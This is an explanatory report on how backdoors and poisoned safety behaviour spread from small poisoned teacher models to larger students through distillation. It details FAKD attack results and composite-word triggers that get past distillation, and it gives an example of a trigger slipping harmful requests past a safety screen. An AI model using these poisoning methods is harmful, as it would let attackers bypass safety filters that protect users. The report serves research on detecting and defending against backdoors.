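# Transfer of backdoors and poisoned safety behavior from weak teacher models to strong students

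## What are backdoors, distillation and weak supervision?

Developers often train one language model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually the larger model. This report covers the opposite arrangement, in which a smaller or less capable model (the weak teacher, or weak supervisor) trains a larger or more capable one (the strong student). It focuses on cases where someone has tampered with the teacher before that training.

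Suppose a company wants a large model to screen the requests users send to its chatbot. Labeling thousands of requests by hand is expensive, so a small model labels each one "safe" or "harmful". The company then fine-tunes the large model on those labels, meaning it continues training the existing model on a new, narrower dataset. But someone with access to the small model's training data had already taught it to label every request that contains a certain phrase "safe". The small model otherwise labels requests well, and nobody at the company knows about the phrase. If the large model learns the same rule, anyone who knows the phrase can get a harmful request past the screen.

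### Backdoors and how to measure them

The planted rule is a backdoor, a behavior that a model shows only when a particular input feature, called the trigger, is present. The trigger in the example is a phrase, but attackers can also use a single word, a sentence structure, a writing style or a topic. The target behavior is what the model does when the trigger appears. Here it is labeling a harmful request as safe, and in other experiments it is complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Poisoning means planting a behavior by altering training data, labels or preference judgments. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using a small number of altered samples to tie the trigger to the target behavior.

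A backdoor differs from an unsafe trait that is always present. If the small model were always too lenient about questions on weapons, anyone who read a few hundred of its labels would see the leniency, and the large model would learn from labels that contain it. A backdoor may leave no visible mark on the labels, because the batch may not include any requests that contain the trigger phrase. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between backdoors and biases, and requires a successful backdoor to be effective when the trigger is present and stealthy when it is absent.

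Two rates measure these properties. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behavior. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it does so. Suppose an auditor learns the phrase and tests both of the company's models on 200 harmful requests, once with the phrase and once without. The counts below are invented.

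| Model | Called safe, with phrase | Called safe, without phrase | ASR | FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 190 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 95% | 5% |
| Large student | 120 of 200 | 14 of 200 | 60% | 7% |

The auditor uses only harmful requests because "safe" is the correct label for a harmless one, and counting correct answers as attacks would inflate both rates. Neither rate means much alone, because a student that called every harmful request safe would score 100% on both. That student would be useless as a screen, but it would have no backdoor. Fu and colleagues therefore also report ASR minus FTR, which is 90 percentage points for the small model above and 53 for the large one.

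The FTR also includes ordinary mistakes. De Muri and colleagues distilled 3-billion-parameter models from an unpoisoned teacher, and the students still gave harmful answers to roughly 10% of harmful prompts, or about 20% when the training data was mathematics. An FTR of 10% in a poisoned teacher's student would therefore not be evidence of poison. It should be compared with the FTR of a student trained in the same way by a clean teacher. A high FTR in the teacher can reveal the backdoor. One poisoned Llama 2 model in the same paper answered 93.3% of triggered harmful prompts and 12.7% of untriggered ones, so a developer collecting its answers would soon find harmful text.

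### How one model supervises another

The transfer data consists of the prompts the student trains on and the teacher's outputs or labels for them. Trigger exposure is the share of transfer prompts that contain the full trigger. If 50 of the 10,000 requests in the company's dataset contain the phrase, exposure is 0.5%. How much the student can learn from a request, with or without the phrase, depends on what information the teacher provides about it.

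**Weak labels** are the least the teacher can pass on. A hard label is just the word "safe" or "harmful". A soft label gives the teacher's probability for each. If $q$ is the small model's probability that a request is safe and $p$ is the large model's, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy

$$L = -\left[\,q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

For a given $q$, the loss is lowest when $p = q$, so training pulls the large model towards the small model's number even when that number is wrong.

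**Sequence distillation** trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. The method comes from machine translation. *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes Kim and Rush's original procedure, in which a big teacher is trained, it translates the source sentences, and the student is trained on those sentences paired with the teacher's translations. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher-written answer $y$, the loss is $-\log p_S(y \mid x)$, where $p_S$ is the student's probability. The developer needs only text from the teacher. In the example, the small model might write a verdict with a sentence of explanation, and the large model would learn to write the same.

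**Logit distillation** goes further and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. (Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into those probabilities.) The standard measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{c}P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

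It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, write the distillation loss as the average divergence over the $L_y$ tokens of an answer:

$$L_{KD}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y}D_{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid y_{<n},x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid y_{<n},x)\big)\right].$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution and $y_{<n}$ is the part of the answer before token $n$.

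The teacher's probabilities show how likely it was to choose other tokens as well as which one it chose, and that can matter a good deal for a backdoor. Suppose the teacher labels two harmful requests "harmful", but gives "safe" a probability of 1% on the first and 30% on the second, because the second resembles the planted phrase. The hard labels are identical. If the student gives "safe" a probability of 1% on the second request, its loss is about 0.01 against the hard label, but its KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities is about 0.78. Only training on the probabilities pushes the student to treat the two requests differently.

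The idea that small probabilities carry useful information goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). In their example, an image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of being a carrot. Those ratios show how the classifier generalizes. To make them easier to learn from, Hinton and colleagues flattened the distribution by raising the temperature, a number that divides the logits before they become probabilities. On handwritten digits, a network with two layers of 1,200 units made 67 test errors. A smaller network with layers of 800 units made 146 when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match the larger network's softened probabilities.

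In a follow-up experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every image of the digit 3 from the transfer data. The distilled network still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after they had corrected a single bias term using that same test set. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. Leaving a category out of the transfer data therefore does not always prevent the student from learning it. But the experiment used a large teacher, a small student and unpoisoned images, so it does not show that a backdoor can spread in the same way.

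**Feature alignment**, which De Muri and colleagues call feature distillation, requires the most access to the teacher. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's internal activations as well as its outputs, so the developer needs the teacher's weights. Small and large models usually have activation vectors of different lengths, so the method also needs a mapping between them.

**On-policy distillation** changes who writes the text. In the methods above, the student trains on finished answers and later has to continue its own, which may contain mistakes it never met in training. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the student write an answer and then correct it token by token with the teacher's probabilities:

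$$L_{OD}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y}D_{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid y_{<n},x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid y_{<n},x)\big)\right].$$

The only difference from the previous loss is the source of $y$. Fu and colleagues use the reverse KL divergence, which swaps $p_S and p_T$. The forward version penalizes the student for assigning low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher, while the reverse version penalizes it for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. In either case the dataset can consist of prompts alone, so someone inspecting it would find no bad answers. The teacher influences the student through the probabilities it assigns during training.

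**Preference scores** are the channel closest to how developers make chatbots behave. The teacher compares two replies to the same user and scores which is better. From such comparisons a developer trains a reward model, which scores replies, and then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. If $M_w(d,c)$ is the weak teacher's score for reply $c$ in conversation $d$, the weak preference label is

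$$y_w=\sigma\big(M_w(d,c_2)-M_w(d,c_1)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A poisoned teacher could prefer the harmful reply whenever the conversation contains the trigger.

Much of the research on these channels uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning introduced in *LoRA* (2021) that needs fewer computing resources than training all the weights. It keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, which together have far fewer entries than $W_0$. The model then computes with $W_0+BA$ in place of $W_0$.

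### The weak-to-strong experiment

Classical distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, because the small model is cheaper to run and the developer wants it to keep as much of the large model's ability as possible. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) instead uses a small model to supervise a large one. Developers steer today's models with human judgments, which works while people can tell good output from bad. A future model might write a million lines of intricate code that no person can check, and humans would then be the weak supervisors. Burns and colleagues could not experiment on such a model, so they used the small model in place of the human.

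Their procedure has three steps. First, they fine-tune a small model on correct labels and let it label a fresh set of examples. They then fine-tune a large model on those weak labels. Finally they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out what it could have done with perfect supervision. The results of the three models give the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

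$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

If the small model in the running example labeled 70% of requests correctly, the large model trained on its labels 80%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR would be 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

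Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model typically recovered around half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT, they usually recovered about 10%. The preference-data result is the most discouraging for safety, because developers use such data to shape a chatbot's conduct.

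*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) ran the same setup with open models instead of OpenAI's, pairing four weak teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the same tasks. Researchers are still studying why a student would outperform the teacher it imitates. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proposes that a limited supply of teacher labels can leave the student too little information to copy all of the teacher's noise.

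The weak teachers of Burns and colleagues mislabeled examples because they lacked the ability to label them correctly, not because anyone had planted errors. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a case closer to poisoning, in which the teacher has learned a misleading shortcut, such as recognizing cows by the pasture behind them. The paper points out that such shortcuts can enter the labels on which the student trains. A backdoor is a shortcut that someone chose deliberately and that ordinary data rarely triggers.

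PGR is therefore a poor way to find a backdoor. If one test request in a thousand contains the trigger phrase, a fully backdoored student loses at most a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, so the company could measure an excellent PGR and still deploy a backdoored screen.

Results from ordinary distillation can't be assumed to apply to strong students either. The main experiments in Fu and colleagues, De Muri and colleagues, and *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) all used students no larger than their teachers. A strong student starts with more knowledge, which might make it less likely to learn a wrong label, or might make it better at detecting exactly when the teacher departs from its usual behavior. The stakes also differ, because the compromised student is the more capable model under weak supervision, rather than the one that is cheaper to run, as in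 ordinary distillation.

### Three things called transfer

Suppose the audit finds that the company's large model calls triggered requests safe. Sumit and colleagues show that saying the backdoor "transferred" could describe several different events.

The student may have inherited the behavior from the outputs of the teacher, the smaller model, in which case it responds to the trigger phrase as the teacher does. This is easiest to establish when no prompt in the transfer data contained the trigger, because the student then had no triggered example to learn from.

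Alternatively, the student may have learned the behavior from poisoned examples in its own data. If 50 requests contained the phrase and were labeled "safe", any model might have learned the rule from them, whoever wrote the labels. To test for this, Sumit and colleagues train a student without a teacher on the same prompts, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the target response for the triggered ones, and compare it with the distilled student. The trigger appeared in 150 of the 3,000 transfer prompts. When it came at the end of the prompt, 1-billion-parameter Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor nearly as well without a teacher as with one of 3 or 4 billion parameters. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student needed its 3-billion-parameter teacher to learn it.

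Finally, the student may have learned a broader or different behavior. It might call any harmful request safe if the request ends in an odd phrase, or respond to the trigger only in one position. ASR measured only on the original phrase could be the same for this student as for one that copied the backdoor exactly, so Sumit and colleagues also measure selectivity, which is how often the exact trigger produces the target behavior minus how often similar control strings do.

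The company's next step depends on this distinction. Replacing the small model would help if the behavior came from its outputs, but would achieve little if a new teacher's labels were mixed with the same 50 poisoned examples. And if the student responds to a whole family of phrases, a filter that blocks only the original phrase will let most of the others through.

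## Can a small poisoned teacher plant a backdoor in a larger student?

A small poisoned teacher can plant a backdoor in a larger student when the student's own training data also contains the trigger. The most direct test used W2SAttack ("weak-to-strong attack"), which researchers posted in September 2024 and renamed FAKD ("feature alignment-enhanced knowledge distillation") in a later revision. The teacher was usually BERT, an older language model whose standard versions have about 110 or 340 million parameters, and the students had between 1.3 and 13 billion.

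Most other experiments on passing backdoors between language models follow the ordinary direction of distillation, in which the student is no larger than the teacher. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports success rates above 80% when poisoned teachers train "mini-LLMs". *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) used teachers of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and students of the same size or smaller. FAKD is still the closest match to a setup with a planted trigger and a larger student.

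### Why LoRA makes a backdoor hard to plant

Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of memory and computing time, so an attacker would rather use LoRA. But a backdoor planted through LoRA often doesn't work, and this problem motivated FAKD.

The researchers showed this on OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using three text classification tasks. The model labels sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and customer reviews (CR) as positive or negative, and sorts news items into four topics (AG's News). The researchers trained OPT on poisoned data without a teacher, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. Each cell below gives the ASR for full fine-tuning, then for LoRA.

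| Attack | Kind of trigger | SST-2 | CR | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Rare characters | 99.23% / 15.51% | 100% / 55.72% | 98.67% / 49.51% |
| InSent | A fixed sentence | 99.78% / 78.22% | 100% / 47.82% | 96.49% / 75.26% |
| SynAttack | A sentence structure | 99.01% / 81.08% | 98.54% / 86.25% | 95.93% / 82.30% |
| ProAttack | The wording of the prompt | 99.89% / 37.84% | 99.79% / 29.94% | 82.07% / 65.93% |

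LoRA produced a lower attack success rate (ASR) than full fine-tuning in every case, by 12 to 84 percentage points. The researchers attribute the gap to how little of the model LoRA changes. With BadNet on SST-2, full fine-tuning approached 100% ASR once the data held more than 250 poisoned examples, while LoRA reached only 54.57% with 1,500. When they increased the share of trainable parameters from 0.12% to 3.68%, LoRA's ASR rose from 15.51% to 74.92%.

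The kind of poisoning probably matters too. In the main experiments, the researchers added the trigger only to examples that already had the target label, which keeps every label correct and makes the poison harder to spot. The target on SST-2 was "negative", so a model can fit the triggered examples by recognizing that the sentences are negative and ignoring the trigger. In a separate test where the poisoned examples also had wrong labels, LoRA reached 60.84% on SST-2 and 89.19% on CR.

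Training settings may explain another part of the gap. The researchers report a single learning rate for their classifiers, and practitioners usually give LoRA a higher rate than full fine-tuning. The LoRA models still classified clean SST-2 sentences well, with 95.00% accuracy against 94.07% for full fine-tuning under BadNet. But a model learns much about sentiment in pretraining and nothing about an arbitrary trigger, so it could learn the task long before the backdoor.

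Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, offer independent support for the gap, with a derivation behind it. They start from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a training step on one input $x'$ also changes the model's output on another input $x$:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta F(x;\theta)^{T}\,\nabla_\theta F(x';\theta).$$

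Here $F$ is the model's output and $\theta$ its trainable parameters. Liang and colleagues assume infinitely wide layers and compare two networks that differ in one layer, which LoRA trains in one network and full fine-tuning trains in the other. The LoRA kernel then equals the full fine-tuning kernel plus a correction that depends on the matrix

$$M=A^{T}A-I,$$

where $A$ is one of LoRA's two thin matrices, with $r$ rows and one column for each of the layer's inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Because $A$ has only $r$ rows, $A^TA$ has at most $r$ nonzero eigenvalues. LoRA's standard initialization puts these at about one third. Subtracting $I$ therefore leaves no positive eigenvalues, and the correction can only reduce how strongly the layer responds to an example. In a layer with 2,048 inputs and $r=8$, LoRA shrinks the response in eight directions and removes it in the other 2,040.

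Liang and colleagues conclude from this that LoRA resists backdoor poisoning better than full fine-tuning, and their experiments support this. They also find that LoRA suffers more from untargeted poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy without tying a behavior to a trigger. Real models have finite layers and apply LoRA to many of them, so the theory supports the direction of the gap in backdoor resistance better than its size.

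LoRA's resistance to change gives a strong student some protection from poison in new fine-tuning data, but very little from poison already in the student. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, by Zhao, Gan and colleagues, found that backdoors planted in a model's weights survived better when fine-tuning updated few parameters than when it updated all of them. In one example from *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), a backdoored BERT still had an attack success rate of 99.70% on SST-2 after LoRA training. A modified version of LoRA cut this to 7.48%.

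### How FAKD trains the student

FAKD avoids LoRA's limits by first putting the backdoor into a model that takes little compute to train in full. The researchers add a linear layer to BERT that converts its internal activations to the same length as the student's, then train all of BERT's weights on poisoned data. Every teacher they used had an ASR above 95%.

They then train the large student with LoRA, again on poisoned data, to minimize a weighted sum of three losses:

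$$\ell=\alpha\,\ell_{ce}+\beta\,\ell_{kd}+\gamma\,\ell_{fa}.$$

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each loss counts. For a training example $x$ with label $y$, the losses are

$$\ell_{ce}=\text{CrossEntropy}\big(f_s(x),y\big),$$

$$\ell_{kd}=\text{MSE}\big(F_s(x),F_t(x)\big),$$

$$\ell_{fa}=\text{mean}\big(\lVert H_s(x)-H_t(x)\rVert_2^2\big).$$

The cross-entropy loss $\ell_{ce}$, the only loss in ordinary LoRA training, compares the student's prediction $f_s(x)$ with the label in the dataset. It trains the student to classify clean text correctly, and the poisoned examples give the student some chance of learning the trigger.

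The logit-matching loss $\ell_{kd}$ is the mean squared error between the student's logits $F_s$ and the teacher's logits $F_t$. It's a form of logit distillation over two or four class labels instead of every possible next token. The feature-matching loss $\ell_{fa}$ is the same error computed on the final hidden states $H_s$ and $H_t$, the activations from which each model computes its logits. It trains the student to represent a triggered sentence internally as the teacher does.

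The teacher's logits can carry information about a trigger that is missing from correct labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a triggered training sentence is negative and the student gives "negative" a logit of 2 and "positive" a logit of −2. The correct label then has a probability of 98%, so the cross-entropy is only about 0.02 and the student has little left to learn from the label. The poisoned teacher reacts to the trigger as well as the sentence, and its logits are 5 and −5. The squared error on each logit is 9, and the student can reduce it by learning that the trigger makes a text look more negative. If that effect grows strong enough, the trigger will also make the student classify a positive sentence as negative. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it would account for why a teacher helps plant the backdoor even when every label is correct.

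### How much the teacher added

The students in the main experiments were OPT-1.3B, Llama 8B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. On SST-2, the researchers poisoned 300 to 1,000 of the 6,920 training examples (roughly 4% to 14%), depending on the attack. The table gives the ASR averaged over the four students, first with LoRA alone and then with FAKD.

| Attack | SST-2 | CR | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 35.91% → 94.39% | 28.84% → 97.29% | 49.45% → 95.52% |
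| InSent | 49.20% → 97.88% | 56.34% → 97.76% | 69.72% → 93.75% |
| SynAttack | 80.36% → 91.44% | 85.25% → 91.40% | 78.87% → 98.59% |
| ProAttack | 65.32% → 98.65% | 56.80% → 97.66% | 56.46% → 98.16% |

FAKD raised the ASR in all 48 combinations of student, attack and task, to at least 86.67%. The LoRA-only students are much like the control that Sumit and colleagues trained without a teacher, so the difference between the two numbers in a cell is what the poisoned teacher added. The teacher added fairly little for SynAttack because the students had mostly learned the backdoor from their own data.

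Average accuracy on clean text fell slightly in all twelve cells, by 0.1 to 3.6 percentage points. The researchers measured only clean accuracy and ASR, so the results don't show the students' FTR or selectivity.

The result also held with a teacher other than BERT and with fine-tuning methods other than LoRA. With GPT-2 as the teacher and OPT-1.3B as the student, FAKD raised BadNet's ASR on SST-2 from 54.57% to 89.77%. ProAttack showed similar gains on the same student and task with three other fine-tuning methods that train few parameters, the largest from 13.64% to 84.16%. The attack also transferred when the teacher and student trained on different text. When the researchers poisoned BERT on IMDB film reviews and the four students on SST-2, BadNet's average ASR rose from 22.13% to 96.53%.

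The baselines vary more than the gains. Changing the teacher's dataset should not affect a student trained without a teacher, yet the LoRA-only Llama student had an ASR of 64.58% for BadNet in the main experiment and 9.46% in the IMDB experiment. The researchers may have changed a setting, or the results may vary a lot from run to run, which is hard to judge because the tables have no error bars. FAKD's advantage is too large and consistent to be noise, but its exact gain in any one case deserves little weight.

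The researchers removed the losses in turn to see which was responsible for the result. These figures are for BadNet with a BERT teacher and an OPT-1.3B student that trained on poisoned data throughout.

| Losses used | SST-2 | CR | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 15.73% | 28.07% | 73.07% |
| Cross-entropy and feature matching | 14.08% | 27.86% | 70.58% |
| Cross-entropy and logit matching | 72.28% | 34.10% | 92.11% |
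| All three | 94.94% | 98.75% | 94.11% |

Feature matching was ineffective without logit matching. This is probably because similar hidden states produce similar answers only if the student also maps them to outputs in a similar way, and the logit loss ties the hidden states to the teacher's answers. Logit matching alone worked on two of the three tasks. On CR, it raised the ASR by only six points, and the ASR reached 98.75% only when the student also matched the teacher's features. An attacker who could see the teacher's logits but not its activations would therefore have had mixed success.

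### The information-bottleneck explanation

The researchers explain these results with the information bottleneck, the idea that a good internal representation discards details of the input and keeps what predicts the label. The usual measure of what it keeps is mutual information. For hidden features $Z$ and labels $Y$ it is

$$I(Z;Y)=\sum_{z,y}p(z,y)\log\frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)},$$

which is zero when the features reveal nothing about the label. The researchers claim that a student's features $Z_s$ contain at least as much information about the target labels under FAKD as under LoRA training alone:

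$$I(Z_s^{\text{FAKD}};Y)\;\ge\;I(Z_s;Y).$$

They call this a corollary, but they assert it more than they derive it. They argue that the fully fine-tuned teacher's features contain a lot of information about the backdoor, and that matching those features passes the information on. The three losses don't guarantee the inequality, though. A student that imitates a smaller model could also lose information it would otherwise have kept, and the small drops in clean accuracy are a hint that this sometimes happens.

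Mutual information with the label is also the wrong quantity to measure here, because an unpoisoned sentiment classifier has features that predict the label very well but has no backdoor. A better test would hold a sentence's content fixed and measure how much the student's output depends on whether the trigger is present. In the researchers' plots of hidden features, the poisoned examples form separate groups under full fine-tuning and FAKD, but not under LoRA. This fits the claim that FAKD students represent the trigger, but the plots don't measure mutual information.

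One of the group's experiments also suggests that LoRA's limits don't fully explain the teacher's effect. They applied FAKD to OPT-1.3B with full fine-tuning and just 50 poisoned SST-2 examples, about 0.7% of the training data. The teacher raised the ASR from 26.51% to 100% for ProAttack and from 74.26% to 96.70% for BadNet. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the student, so the teacher had no such restriction to overcome. It seems more likely that the teacher makes each poisoned example more informative. This helps whenever the student would otherwise learn too little from the poison, either because few of its weights can change or because it is trained on few triggers.

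### What the student's own data contributed

The most important experiment for weak supervision is in one row of an appendix table. With Llama-13B as the student and BadNet as the attack, the backdoor did not transfer when the researchers kept the poisoned teacher but gave the student clean data.

| Poisoned teacher | Poisoned student data | SST-2 | CR | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Yes | 30.36% | 16.84% | 27.56% |
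| Yes | No | 2.42% | 1.87% | 2.21% |
| Yes | Yes | 99.45% | 97.71% | 97.39% |

Ordinary classification mistakes would produce an attack success rate (ASR) of about 2%. Each source of poison alone affected the larger model much less than the two together, so the teacher amplified a backdoor that was already present in the student's data. On clean text, a well-hidden backdoor leaves the teacher's logits and features close to those of an unpoisoned model, so the student has nothing unusual to copy. De Muri and colleagues later found that most earlier backdoors also fail to pass to students through distillation, and they suspect that the triggers occur too rarely in the transfer data.

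This control covers only one attack and one student, and the teacher's logits covered at most four classes. When a teacher outputs probabilities for every possible next token, each example gives the student much more information about the teacher. Mansurov and colleagues found that logit distillation could pass a refusal backdoor to students that had seen no backdoor examples, although those students were no larger than their teachers. FAKD's clean-data result is therefore good evidence about small classifiers but weaker evidence about chatbots.

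The table also lacks a student trained on poisoned data by a clean teacher, so some of the gain could come from distillation itself and not from the poison in the teacher. That seems unlikely, because the same group later used a small clean teacher to remove backdoors, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also didn't compare BERT with a large teacher poisoned in the same way, so we can't tell from the results whether a small teacher is better or worse at planting a backdoor than a large one.

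FAKD also assumes a powerful attacker. In the example of the company that screens chatbot requests, someone tampered with the small model's training data and had no further access. To use FAKD, that person would also have to put the phrase into the large model's training data, choose its losses and run its training. Anyone with that much control could plant the backdoor without a teacher by fully fine-tuning the large model. Full fine-tuning gave an ASR of 99.23% for BadNet on OPT-1.3B. FAKD reduces the resources needed for the attack, though the researchers note that training the teacher requires additional resources.

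The attacker in Fu and colleagues has far less control, because other people choose the training settings and run the distillation after the attacker releases a poisoned teacher. The two cases are most similar when the developer also trains on data from the teacher's publisher, which Fu and colleagues allow for, because the publisher could then poison both the teacher and the data. To reproduce FAKD's conditions, the developer would still have to match the teacher's logits and hidden states. The researchers did not test what happens when a developer trains only on the small model's hard labels.

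All but two of the tests used short classification tasks. In the other two, FAKD raised the ASR from 83.97% to 94.91% on summary writing and from 61.41% to 99.44% on mathematical problems, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. The results table for these two tests does not give the size of either model, and the researchers list the limited choice of teachers for complex generation tasks as a weakness of the method. They did not test whether a student would comply with harmful requests. A model that labels requests "safe" or "harmful" does much the same job as the classifiers in these experiments, so the results apply more directly to the company's screen than to the chatbot behind it.

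## Does a backdoor survive distillation when the student never sees the trigger?

In the FAKD experiments, a poisoned BERT teacher passed no measurable backdoor to a 13-billion-parameter Llama trained on clean data. Later experiments with larger teachers mostly had the same result, but some backdoors did transfer. In those cases, the student learned from the teacher's output probabilities as well as its text, and the backdoor had probably changed those probabilities slightly on ordinary prompts.

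### Why transfer should usually fail

Let $T$ be a clean teacher and $T^{*}$ a poisoned copy of it. Suppose the two give identical probabilities for every next token throughout the transfer data. Any student $S$ then has the same distillation loss with either teacher:

$$L(S;T^{*})=L(S;T)\quad\text{for every }S.$$

If a backdoored teacher and a clean teacher assign identical probabilities on the transfer data, distilling from either would take the same training steps and produce the same student. The same holds for sequence distillation, because the two teachers would write the same text on average. A backdoor can therefore reach the student only if it changes the teacher's outputs on the transfer data, though the change may be too small for a person to notice.

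Attackers who want to hide a backdoor usually pick a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text and train the teacher to behave normally without it. De Muri and colleagues tested whether six published backdoors survive distillation. Their teachers were 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models that answered harmful requests when triggered, and each student was a clean Llama 2 Chat model of the same size. The students learned to match the teacher's logits on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions. The trigger words occur in roughly 1% of those instructions or not at all. The researchers then gave the models 300 harmful requests, and another language model judged the answers.

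| Backdoor | Kind of trigger | Teacher ASR | Student ASR | Student FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | One rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| MTBA | Any one of several triggers | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA | Several triggers together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Sleeper | A short phrase | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| VPI | A topic | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| RLHF-p | A word at the end of the prompt | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

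No student exceeded an ASR of 5.7%, and the trigger raised no student's compliance rate by more than three percentage points. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, so little could have transferred to their students. RLHF-p is the most convincing case of a backdoor failing to transfer, because the teacher answered nearly all triggered requests and its student answered almost none.

The RLHF-p teacher's leniency without the trigger also mostly failed to transfer, and its student had an FTR of only 1.3%. Alpaca consists largely of harmless instructions, which lenient and strict models would answer in much the same way.

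### How a trigger made of common words gets through

De Muri and colleagues then built a backdoor that does transfer. Its trigger is a combination of words that are each common in the transfer data but rarely occur together, so the teacher seldom shows the target behavior while the developer is collecting its answers. But the teacher learned the backdoor from prompts containing all the words, and that training did little to teach it that one word alone should have no effect. Each word therefore makes the target behavior slightly more likely, and the student sees the individual words thousands of times.

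In one version of the experiment, the target behavior was answering in French. Suppose the teacher's log-odds of starting an answer in French are −10 on an ordinary prompt, and each of three trigger words adds 4 (these numbers are invented).

| Trigger words in the prompt | Log-odds of French | Probability of French |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 0.005% |
| One | −6 | 0.25% |
| Two | −2 | 12% |
| Three | 2 | 88% |

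On 1,000 prompts with one trigger word, this teacher would write two or three French answers, which a developer might dismiss as glitches. But its probabilities show the rise from 0.005% to 0.25% on every prompt. A student that starts at 0.005% has a KL divergence from the teacher of only about 0.007 at that first token, but the mismatch is always in the same direction, so training keeps correcting it. If the student learns that each word adds 4 to the log-odds, it will answer in French 88% of the time when all three appear, even if it never saw them together.

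Real models don't add up evidence this neatly, which may be why the students' backdoors were weaker than their teachers'. In the main experiments, the teacher was Llama 3.1 8B and the student was Llama 3.2 3B. With a three-word trigger chosen for Alpaca, the teacher complied with 99.0% of triggered harmful requests. The student distilled on Alpaca complied with 23.9%, and with 1.9% when the trigger was absent. For the French backdoor, the student complied with 62.8% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and again 1.9% when it was absent.

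With the composite trigger, the Llama 2 teacher from the first test had an ASR of 96.3%, close to the 93.3% for RLHF-p, but the student's ASR was 25.3%, compared with 2.0% for RLHF-p. Since the models and transfer data were the same and the teachers' backdoors were similarly strong, the kind of trigger is the most likely reason for the difference. However, the two teachers learned their backdoors from different training data, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

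De Muri and colleagues found more direct support for this explanation by removing every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the trigger words, then gradually putting those instructions back. The student's backdoor became stronger as it trained on more of them. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one trigger word, probably because these were by far the most common.

The Alpaca student occasionally saw the full trigger, as all three words occurred together in 128 instructions, or about 0.25%. This may matter little for the jailbreak backdoor, since a harmless instruction gives the teacher no harmful request to comply with. For the French backdoor, the teacher probably answered most of the 128 in French, so the student would have had some ordinary poisoned examples to learn from, which can help transfer. But the backdoor doesn't require full exposure, because the researchers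 also report strong transfer with ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations in which the chosen trigger words never occurred together.

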